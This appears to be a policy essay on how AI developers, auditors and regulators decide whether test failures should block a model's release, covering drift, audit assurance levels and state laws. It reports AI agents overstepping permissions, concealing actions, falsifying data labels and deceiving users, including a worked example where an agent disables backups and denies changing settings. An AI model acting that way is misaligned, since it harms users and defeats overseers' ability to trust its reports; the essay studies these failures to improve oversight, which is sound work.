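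OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk" also gets easier to meet as the existing risk rises. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with weaker safeguards adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a major attack. This increases the chance by half if it was 1%, but by only a twentieth if careless competitors had already pushed it to 10%, even though the model does just as much harm. OpenAI should therefore judge the added risk by its absolute size.

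OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor puts a floor under its safeguards, but the competitor decides how high the floor is.

### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

That floor could be very low. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each model's results over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

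| Agent | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All of these agents are on the market. If a new agent only had to be no worse than the worst of them, it could cheat in six runs out of ten and pass. If it had to match the best, every other agent in the table would fail.

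Using each developer's own previous model as the baseline does not solve the problem. A successor to Gemini 3.8 Flash could cheat in 40% of runs and count as a great improvement, while a successor to GPT-6.2 Astra that cheated in 2% of runs would fail, even though every other company's agent in the table cheated more often. The rule is hardest on the developer with the best record, and it gives every developer a reason not to improve a model beyond the level it is sure its next model can match.

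The rankings also depend on the test. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The margins of error are wide too. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 both scored 4.1%, but the true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Such results can separate Grok 4.7 from Claude Fable 5.2, but they can't reliably show that one of the better agents is no worse than another.

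### Errors that build up

Even with the right predecessor and a good test, a developer can release a series of models that are each only slightly worse than the last, and the small declines add up. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) describes the same problem in accounting, using the example of a company that overstates a liability by $20 a year for five years. Each year, management looks only at the new $20, decides that it is immaterial and leaves it uncorrected. By the end of the fifth year, the liability is $100 too high.

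The rollover method counts only the error that arose in the current year. The alternative, the iron curtain method, counts everything wrong with the balance sheet at year-end, here the full $100. The SEC staff knew of companies that had used the rollover method until the accumulated error was so large that correcting it would have materially distorted that year's income. Some of them then proposed leaving the error on the balance sheet forever. The staff responded that companies must measure an error both ways and adjust their accounts if it is material under either method.

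Now suppose a developer accepts any new coding agent whose failure rate is no more than 0.2 percentage points above its predecessor's. The original agent exceeds its permissions in 0.5% of tasks, and each of the next five releases is 0.15 points worse than the one before. As in the earlier example, customers give the agent 500 million tasks a year and the average failure costs $2.

| Release | Failure rate | Increase since last release | Increase since original | Expected harm per year |
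|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50% | – | – | $5.0 million |
| 1 | 0.65% | 0.15 points | 0.15 points | $6.5 million |
| 2 | 0.80% | 0.15 points | 0.30 points | $8.0 million |
| 3 | 0.95% | 0.15 points | 0.45 points | $9.5 million |
| 4 | 1.10% | 0.15 points | 0.60 points | $11.0 million |
| 5 | 1.25% | 0.15 points | 0.75 points | $12.5 million |

Every release passes the developer's rule, but the fourth exceeds the $10 million a year that the regulator in that example would tolerate, and the fifth fails two and a half times as often as the original.

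The developer might not notice the individual steps. In a test of 5,000 tasks, the original agent would fail about 25 times and the first new release about 32 or 33 times, a difference that chance could easily produce. After each release, the developer could truthfully report that the decline from the previous one was not statistically significant. But the fifth release would fail about 62 times, and chance would be very unlikely to explain so large a difference from the original agent.

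OpenAI made a small-scale judgment of this kind when Astra did worse than Sol at safely handling hateful requests that included images. The company noted that the difference was not statistically significant. A developer can fairly say this about one result in one release, but if it says so every time, it may be overlooking a steady decline.

Under the usual approach, a model passes whenever a test fails to show that it is worse, so a small test works in the developer's favor. One remedy is to require the developer to show that the model is not worse by more than a stated margin. With 5,000 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the first increase in the table runs from roughly −0.15 to +0.45 points. Since the top of that range is well above the permitted 0.2, the developer would need to run a larger test before releasing the model.

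### Keeping a fixed reference model

A developer can limit drift by keeping one earlier model as a fixed reference and testing every release against it as well as against the previous release. In the table, a developer that allowed a total increase of 0.5 points over the original model would have stopped at the fourth release.

Comparison with the current model is still necessary. Suppose the reference model fails in 2% of tasks, the current model in 0.5% and the new one in 1.5%. The new model does better than the reference but fails three times as often as the current model, which customers already have. The SEC staff found a similar fault in accounting's iron curtain method, under which a company can miss a large distortion of one year's income as long as the final balance sheet is correct.

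To make these comparisons, a developer has to keep the reference model in working order and rerun it on each new set of tests, rather than rely on old scores. OpenAI warns that results in its earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. For Astra, it increased the number of misalignment categories it tracks from 6 to 11. The developer also has to leave the reference model unchanged, because a model that receives updates can drift like any other. OpenAI's comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

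Eventually the reference will be too old to be useful. OpenAI dropped two of its prompt injection tests because recent models score too high for the tests to distinguish them, and a model from several years ago may be unable to attempt the long tasks on which new kinds of failure appear. When the developer chooses a new reference, it should run the old and new references on the same tests and include the difference between them in later comparisons. If the developer in the example switched its reference to release 3 and left out that difference, release 5 would seem only 0.30 points worse instead of 0.75.

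Accountants also have an advantage over AI developers, because the right amount of error in a set of accounts is zero. A reference model has failures of its own, and comparing later models with it cannot show whether those failures were acceptable. Someone has to decide that separately, by setting a numerical limit or by judging the failures in context.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes roughly this approach. A developer can do less for a new model, such as not using independent outside evaluators, if the model is about as safe as a reference model, or safer. The new model must not outscore the reference on relevant tests by more than a negligible margin, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The reference model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment and had its risks judged acceptable. But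 a model that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025 can also qualify if the developer has no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Some reference models may therefore never have had a full assessment under the code.

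## The case for an outside body setting or applying the standard

A developer that judges its own model can set a lenient threshold, excuse a failure it should take seriously, or compare the model with a poor one. It also profits if the model passes, so supporters of an outside body argue that the developer should not be the only judge of the model's failures.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) argues that governments should be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Writing the day after OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, Jackson approved of the decision but found it "incredibly worrying that OpenAI is the one making this call at all." Some of the reasons are specific to OpenAI, which had repeatedly failed to contain its models during internal use and apparently did not tell officials for weeks after its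 agents accessed Australian government medical data. The broader reason is commercial pressure. Some users reacted to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and Jackson thinks that companies trailing the leaders have huge incentives to rush past safety concerns.

OpenAI did resist these incentives, but Jackson objects to having to rely on a company to do so. One good decision is weak evidence of how a competitor would decide, or how OpenAI would in a worse year.

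The model that OpenAI did release, GPT-6 Astra, shows what an outside tester can add. OpenAI's own tests had found less serious misbehavior than in GPT-5.6 Sol. On September 28, the UK's AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. As Jackson recounts, Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. The two sets of tests measured different things, so both results could be right. But the model was already on the market, and AISI could only publish its result.

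### Four levels of assurance

An outside body can set the standard, by deciding how bad a result must be to stop a release, or it can apply someone else's standard. Financial auditors mostly do the second. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose something similar for developers of the most capable models. Independent auditors would see confidential information, check whether a developer's safety claims are true, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

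Some audits would justify more confidence than others, so the proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with its safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
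| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of logs, full safety cases, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | The inner workings of all models, and any process or decision | Deception that also compromises the monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Hardware, tamper-evident records and facilities, with unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways of evading inspection |

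Brundage and colleagues would make AAL-1 the minimum for all frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-year and thought the two higher levels might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment.

A high assurance level means that the auditor is confident in the conclusion, which may be that the safeguards are very poor. A customer who saw only "AAL-3" on a company's website could tell how thorough the audit was, but not whether it found the company safe.

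The proposal often uses "material" in roughly its everyday sense of "significant." At AAL-3, auditors directly verify "all material aspects" of a safety case, and their certification weakens automatically when "material changes" occur. At the highest level, they can rule out "materially significant deception" by the company. The descriptions of the levels do not specify how large a change has to be, or whose decision it has to affect. Auditors are left to judge this, which is hard because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, a seemingly modest change, such as relaxing a filter, can materially alter how easily people can misuse a model. An auditor could borrow the test from securities law and ask whether the change would have mattered to a reasonable person deciding on the release.

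The proposal also doesn't specify which failures should block a release. One of its sample conclusions for AAL-2 is that the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment." That finding is valuable because a company under pressure may skip its own checks, but it doesn't show whether the gate was strict enough. An auditor could truthfully confirm that a model had passed even if the developer's rule was as lenient as xAI's limit on dishonesty.

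The proposal fixes a problem with rules that cover only public releases. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because it may have a well-controlled flagship product and also a riskier internal model, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

### Duties to publish, report, submit to audits and withhold a model

Governments have started to regulate release decisions, mostly through duties that don't prohibit a release. These duties require developers to publish their rules and test results, report risks or incidents to the authorities, or undergo an outside audit. A failed evaluation blocks a release only if the developer has a duty not to release the model.

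| Regime | Publish | Report | Undergo an audit | Not release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Summaries, where necessary | Yes, to the EU's AI Office | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Yes, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes, to the state | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Yes | Yes, to the state | No | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | Yes, to the state | Yearly, from 2028 | No |
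| White House Accord | A roadmap for safety controls | To a committee of the company's own board | Yes, with no completion date | No |

The EU code comes closest to defining a blocking failure. Its signatories agree to set criteria in advance for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable, including measurable tiers and a margin of safety. They may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or keeping it off the market, and then assess the risks again.

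However, the developer both writes and applies the criteria. A company with lax criteria could accept a risk that a stricter competitor would not, and both could be following the code. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can separately ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. An outside body can therefore overrule a developer in Europe, but neither the code nor the act specifies a test result that would require it to do so.

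The code also requires each signatory to choose who will check its risk management, either its own staff or an outside firm. That person or team must report the results to the board or an equivalent body, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025).

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for developers under the law: publishing a safety framework, posting a report before releasing a new model, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and reporting critical safety incidents. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. If they do, they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*).

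If a developer's framework says the developer won't release a model above a certain threshold, and the developer releases one anyway, California can seek a penalty for breaking the framework. The law gives some force to a blocking rule that a company has chosen to adopt, but it doesn't require any company to adopt one.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by barring developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. The legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a stricter version of SB 53. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a comparable ban, but the amended act follows SB 53 instead. The "unreasonable risk" standard would not have specified which test results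 should concern developers, but it would have let a court decide that without relying on the developer's own criteria.

The Illinois law closely tracks the definitions and structure of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is an independent audit. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire a third party to check their compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from transparency to verification. But because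 the auditor checks compliance, a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework should pass.

State lawmakers also use the word "material." *California SB 53* (2025), a law reproduced by ETO AGORA, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a bill, both define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of very large harm. California defines that harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Unlike in securities law, "material" here seems to mean real and substantial, and California's definition sets no minimum probability for the harm.

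Because the definition covers only very large harms, most behavior failures fall outside it. A coding agent that exceeds its permissions in 1.4% of tasks could do millions of dollars of damage a year without any one incident approaching $1 billion. The definition would also usually exclude deceiving users about ordinary work, which was one of the failures that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The rules on incidents are narrow too. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting, because California's definition concentrates on death, injury, and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation.

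### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a "morally binding" commitment to four layers of control, quoted in Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, empower an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

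In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for their safety controls by December 31. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold the board committee's first compliance review by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors may therefore start a month before they have a standard to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

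Under the Accord, the auditor checks only whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended." A monitor could work as intended and report that a model deceives its users. The company would be expected to fix the problem, but no test result stops a release under the Accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

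Some bills in Congress would require audits of frontier developers, according to Goyal and colleagues. For now, no American law or agreement described here defines a blocking failure, and the European code leaves the definition to the company.

### Two releases that outsiders tried to influence

Outsiders have occasionally tried to change a release when no law required them to. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch beforehand. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the model would go first to a short list of trusted partners and that the government would be "approving access customer by customer." The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one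 for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy.

This intervention was stronger than any the state laws provide for, because officials were to choose who could use the model. But it concerned a dangerous capability, for which limiting access is a sensible remedy, rather than a defect in the model's behavior. There was also no public standard, so other developers could not tell which capabilities would lead to the same request, and the public could not tell whether officials had asked for too much or too little.

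Later plans may not make this much clearer. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a personal blog post, describes a framework that officials reviewed with four companies in August. Developers could submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release, and the threshold is classified. There are good reasons to hide details that would help an attacker, but outsiders cannot check whether a model has crossed a secret threshold, so it loses one of the main advantages of a numerical limit.

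The other case involved a private evaluator, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In 2025 Anthropic asked Apollo to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. According to the model's system card, published that May, Apollo advised against deploying this version, either inside the company or outside, because it strategically deceived people at such high rates. Anthropic attributed much of the problem to a fault it already knew about, which made the early version too willing to follow harmful instructions. It said it had largely fixed this, and released a later version.

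Apollo's advice was unusually clear for an outside evaluation, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it. But it applied to an earlier version that customers never received, so it could not show whether the released version was unsafe or whether the repair had worked. No rule required Anthropic to have Apollo test the released version or approve its release. An evaluator's objection would carry more weight if the developer had to answer it with new evidence about the released version, preferably from the same evaluator.

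### Thresholds shared between developers

Developers could also set a standard together. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs announced the company's support for "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane said OpenAI would work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government help, starting with how they monitor their models. Lehane also said that these standards would supplement mandatory national rules, and that developers should slow down if they could not otherwise meet a bar.

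A shared bar would reduce a developer's conflict of interest but not remove it. A developer that holds back a model alone loses customers to its competitors, and it would lose fewer if they had to meet the same bar. In the earlier example, where a bad release did 99 times as much harm as a needless delay, the developer's own interests led it to accept up to about a 9% chance that a model was unfit. If a shared bar halved the developer's loss from stopping, that figure would fall to about 5%, still well above the 1% at which someone who counted every loss would stop.

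Companies that write a common standard may set it at a level they all already meet. A standard that only large companies can afford could keep out smaller competitors, although Lehane says the requirements should apply only to the handful of laboratories with the most capable systems. Lehane does not say what the thresholds should be, and until developers agree on them, the proposal cannot block a release.

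### Time and expertise

Few people can judge whether a frontier model is safe, and many of them work for the companies that build these models. Money is probably less of an obstacle, since a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois requires to have an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organizations pool their specialists and that the field set up an accreditation program, but they admit that the number of auditors has to grow quickly without lowering quality.

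Gomez and colleagues' analysis suggests how to use scarce experts better. Auditing a model's behavior requires AI safety specialists, and the results go out of date quickly. Auditing the systems around the model, such as access controls and incident response, relies more on skills that computer security auditors already have. Auditing a company's governance, such as who can override a failed test, requires the least technical knowledge, and its findings last longest. Ordinary auditors could therefore check whether a developer followed its release procedure, leaving specialists free to decide whether the failures were serious.

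Rules and audits are also slow compared with AI development. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model release about every 110 days. At that rate, there will be roughly five releases between the signing of the Illinois law in July 2026 and the start of its audit requirement in January 2028. After that, there will be one yearly audit for every three releases. Auditors may find that a developer should have withheld a model only after customers have been using it for months.

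Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine a company's governance once or twice a year, carry out an extra review when it releases a model or has a serious incident, and monitor fast-changing parts automatically. Only the review before a release can block it. To finish in time, evaluators may have to start with an early version of the model, as Apollo did, and then repeat the most important tests on the final one.

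### What auditors get to see

An auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show can miss important failures. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices answering seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) similarly questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

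Companies have some reason to limit access, since auditors could leak trade secrets or help someone steal a model. To find out how much access auditors need, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to do three auditing tasks, and varied how much of the target model each network could see, how many queries it had and how large it was:

- To estimate whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditing network helped more than seeing inside the model.
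- To catch a developer that passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another, seeing inside the model was decisive.
- To detect lies by four large language models, seeing one internal layer made most of the difference. With unfamiliar kinds of lies, deeper access did not always help, but a larger auditing network did.

The first two tasks used small models built for the experiment, so the results may not hold for a system like Astra. They still suggest that a developer and an auditor could negotiate over access. A company that will not expose a whole model could offer more queries for some tests and a view of one layer for others. But if the auditor suspects that the company is manipulating the evidence, extra queries are a poor substitute for access.

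If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as auditing standards already allow. For a release decision, that could mean counting an evaluation as failed if the company did not let the auditor check it.

### Incentives of the outside judge

Most financial auditors depend on fees from the companies they audit. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee auditors. It also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, though those companies still pay for the audits.

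AI evaluators have proposed similar rules for themselves. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. It says these evaluators should keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks companies to use several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree.

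These conditions would stop a company from paying for a favorable result, but the company could still decline to rehire an evaluator who gave an unfavorable one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and waiting periods for people moving between the industry and its auditors. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. They also propose a nonprofit, modeled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

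Some professional auditors also want rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the White House Accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both pieces come from people whose firms could win business from such rules, but the concern is reasonable, because a company that only has to hire *an* auditor by a deadline can pick a cheap and undemanding one.

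A government agency would not depend on fees in this way, but it could have the opposite bias. Officials get the blame when a model they approved causes a disaster, and they seldom hear from people who would have benefited from a model they blocked. Suppose an agency gives full weight to the loss from a bad release but only a tenth of the proper weight to the loss from a needless delay. If the first loss is again 99 times the second, the agency would block a model when the probability that it is unfit exceeds about 0.1%, although the right threshold is 1%. Proportionally, that is roughly as far off as the developer's 9%, but in the other direction. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons and allowing developers to appeal would help.

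### Fraud and internal audit

Financial auditors also have a poor record of finding fraud. In *Occupational Fraud 2024*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 1,921 cases, mostly of employees cheating their employers. External audits were the first to detect only 3% of them, compared with 14% for internal audits and 43% for tips. An external audit is mainly a check on the accounts, and these figures do not count the frauds that it deters. Even so, they give reason to doubt that a few weeks of outside testing would expose a developer that is hiding something. Brundage and colleagues likewise say that audits at their two lower levels can find mistakes but are less likely to find deliberate deception.

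Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check a company's controls and report to its board without having to go through the executives whose work they examine. They can see more than most outsiders and are present throughout the year. Gomez and colleagues favor having a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The chief audit executive could control who sees the most sensitive information, and the specialists would add independence.

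Before each release, internal auditors could check whether staff had reported every failed evaluation, whether they had rerun a test until the model passed, and whether anyone had overruled an objection. Outside auditors would struggle to reconstruct all of this a year later. But internal auditors work for a company that wants to release its model, and they may own its shares, so they are better placed to report a failure to the board than to decide on the public's behalf that it is acceptable.

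The board committees that companies promised under the Accord could use both internal and outside auditors. A company could agree that if either auditor objected to a release, it would wait until the committee had overruled the objection in writing and sent its reasons to a regulator. An auditor could then make an evaluation failure block a release, at least temporarily, but the committee would have the final say.

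## One set of test results judged by each approach

A board committee that overrules an auditor may have judged the same evidence differently. The following invented example shows how the four approaches can lead to different decisions about the same model.

A developer has finished a new model that answers questions and also works as an office agent. Customers give the current model 50 million agent tasks a year. The developer tests both models and gets these results:

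| Test | New model | Current model | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 10,000 prompts | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1% |
| Unauthorized actions, 10,000 agent tasks | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Actions hidden from the user, 400 runs | 1 | 0 | None |
| Biological-weapons knowledge, 100 questions | 78% | 77% | 80% |

The developer chose the limits before testing. One is a capability threshold of 80% on the biology questions, and the developer doesn't have the safeguards ready for a model that reaches it. The new model answered 78 of the 100 questions correctly and refused to answer four.

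Evaluators found the hidden action by reading the full records of 400 agent tasks. The agent took unauthorized actions in eight tasks and told the user about them in seven. In the eighth, a user had asked it to speed up a slow report. The agent turned off the server's nightly backup to free capacity, then told the user it had not changed any settings.

### Fixed limits

A developer that relies on fixed limits would release the model, because it meets all three. Adding a rule on concealment could change that, depending on its wording. A ban on any hidden action would block the model, but a limit of 0.5% of runs would allow it, since the agent hid an action in only one of 400 runs, or 0.25%. That action was one of eight unauthorized actions, or 12.5%, so a 5% limit on the share of unauthorized actions that are hidden would block the model.

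The biology result depends on how the developer counts refusals. A model that refuses a question may still know the answer, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct. One of its tests has 60 questions on the practical know-how needed to create biological threats, and a threshold of 80%. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% on it, or 90.00% with refusals counted as correct. The new model in the example would score 82% by that method and reach the threshold. A developer therefore has to set the scoring method when it sets the limit, or it can later choose whichever method gives the result it wants.

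### Judgment in context

Reviewers who read the record of the hidden action would probably delay the release. Turning off a backup does no harm until the server fails, and a user who knows about it can turn the backup on again, but this user had no reason to check. The new model also takes unauthorized actions more often than the current one and is less reliable in telling users about them.

A single hidden action doesn't have to block a release, though. OpenAI released Astra after Apollo Research, the outside evaluator, caught it falsifying data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task (0.17%, not far below the rate in the example). OpenAI could point out that GPT-5.6 Sol had done the same in 36 of 100 runs, and that Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained the harm bad data would do. The developer in the example can't claim a similar improvement,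 because its current model hid nothing in the runs that evaluators read.

The reviewers could learn more by repeating the backup task a few hundred times and asking the agent afterward what it had changed. Apollo asked similar follow-up questions of Astra, which sometimes repeated the false claim or withheld a correction. If the new agent did that too, the reviewers would have good reason to block it. If it never hid the change again, they could reasonably release it with a monitor that reports every settings change to the user.

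### Comparison with the current model

A developer that requires the new model to be no worse than the current one would object to the unauthorized actions. They rose from 150 to 200 in 10,000 tasks, an increase that would rarely arise by chance. The developer would give much less weight to the hidden action, because one case against none in 400 runs is hardly a difference.

The developer then has to decide whether fewer harmful answers make up for more unauthorized actions. If people use the model equally often for questions and for agent tasks, and the test results hold in ordinary use, the new model prevents three harmful answers for every five unauthorized actions it adds. Total harm then falls only if the average harmful answer does more than about 1.7 times as much damage as the average unauthorized action. That may well be true, but the customers who lose their backups would still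 be worse off.

The SEC staff's rule for accounts is stricter. A company must first ask whether each error is material by itself, and if one is, no other error can cancel it. For example, it cannot excuse a material overstatement of revenue by overstating its expenses by the same amount. Under a similar rule, the developer would have to ask whether the extra unauthorized actions were serious enough by themselves to stop the release. If they were, the developer could not offset them with the fall in harmful answers.

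A comparison also depends on how finely the developer divides the results. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, Astra drew fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Astra would therefore pass a rule about the total but fail a rule about each category. OpenAI has since put some limit on such trade-offs, at least for monitoring. It says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain point, which it did not specify, unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to unfamiliar situations.

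### Decision by an outside body

An outside body could reach any of these verdicts. An auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its own rules would pass the model, since none of the rules covers concealment. A regulator with its own rule against deceiving users could block its release.

It can be unclear which rules apply. OpenAI's two frameworks define the worst harms differently, so an assessor would need to know which one to use before deciding whether a borderline result was acceptable.

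The verdict also depends on what the outside body sees. If the developer sends only the three scores that have limits, the regulator will not learn about the backup. If it leaves out the number of refusals, the regulator cannot work out that the biology score could be 82%. Even full access may not be enough if time is short. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read its chain of thought at high volume for only two of them. OpenAI reports that the UK's AISI could not complete its tests of how easily monitors can catch Astra when it works as an agent. An assessor on that schedule might not read the one record in 400 that matters.

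### Changing one fact at a time

Each column after the first changes one fact and leaves the rest of the example alone.

| Approach | Original example | Ten times as many users | A tenth as much testing | A cheap fix for unauthorized actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Release | Release, unless the limits depend on use | Release | Release, with or without the fix |
| Judgment in context | Delay | Delay | Probably release | Apply the fix, then recheck for hidden actions |
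| Comparison | Delay, unless fewer harmful answers make up for it | Delay, with less to offset the rise | Release | Release with the fix |
| Outside body | Depends on its rules and evidence | May gain the power to require an audit | May ask for more tests | Depends on whether its rules consider cost |

**Ten times as many users.** Suppose the new model is so much better that customers give it 500 million tasks a year. Its test scores stay the same, so it still meets the fixed limits. But if the developer had derived those limits from a tolerable amount of yearly harm, they would fall to 0.1% for harmful answers and 0.25% for unauthorized actions, and the new model would far exceed both. The current model would also exceed them with that many users, so going back to it would not solve the problem.

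At these rates, the new model would take 10 million unauthorized actions a year, against 750,000 for the current one. If people also asked it ten times as many questions, it would give nearly seven times as many harmful answers as the current model, despite its lower rate. There would then be no improvement to offset the rise in unauthorized actions. The developer could still defend the release if most of the new customers came from a competitor whose agent was more dangerous.

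Reviewers judging in context would already have delayed the model, but tenfold growth in use makes a mild remedy harder to accept. If one task in 400 involves a hidden action, the number of such tasks would rise from 125,000 to 1.25 million a year. The growth could also raise the developer's revenue enough for Illinois to require an audit.

Now suppose the developer ran only a tenth as many agent tasks, 1,000 on each model, and evaluators read 40 records instead of 400. At the same failure rates, the new model would take unauthorized actions in 20 tasks and the current one in 15. Chance could easily explain that difference, so the developer would drop its main objection. If the agent hides an action in one run out of 400, the evaluators would also have about a 90% chance of seeing no hidden actions.

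The model would be as dangerous as before, but two of the approaches would now favor releasing it. It would also still pass the fixed limits, although a result of 20 in 1,000 is consistent with a true rate of about 3%, which is above the 2.5% limit. If the developer had to show that the true rate was below the limit, the new model would pass with 10,000 tasks but not with 1,000. An outside body could impose the same requirement by refusing to reach a conclusion until the developer ran more tests.

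Suppose an engineer can cut unauthorized actions from 2.0% to 1.2% in a day by adding a line to the agent's instructions that tells it to ask before changing any settings. The fixed limits give the developer no reason to do this, since the model already passes. A developer that compares the new model with the current one has a strong reason, because 1.2% is better than the current model's 1.5%, and it would no longer need to argue that an improvement elsewhere makes up for more unauthorized actions.

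Reviewers judging in context could weigh how hard a failure is to fix, as the SEC staff did for immaterial accounting errors. The staff thought leaving a known error in the books was unlikely to be reasonable if the company could correct it with little cost or delay. But the bulletin, as quoted in the Journal of Accountancy, also says, "Thousands of dollars ordinarily should not be spent conserving hundreds." Reviewers might therefore accept 2.0% if fixing it required months of retraining, but not if it took a day.

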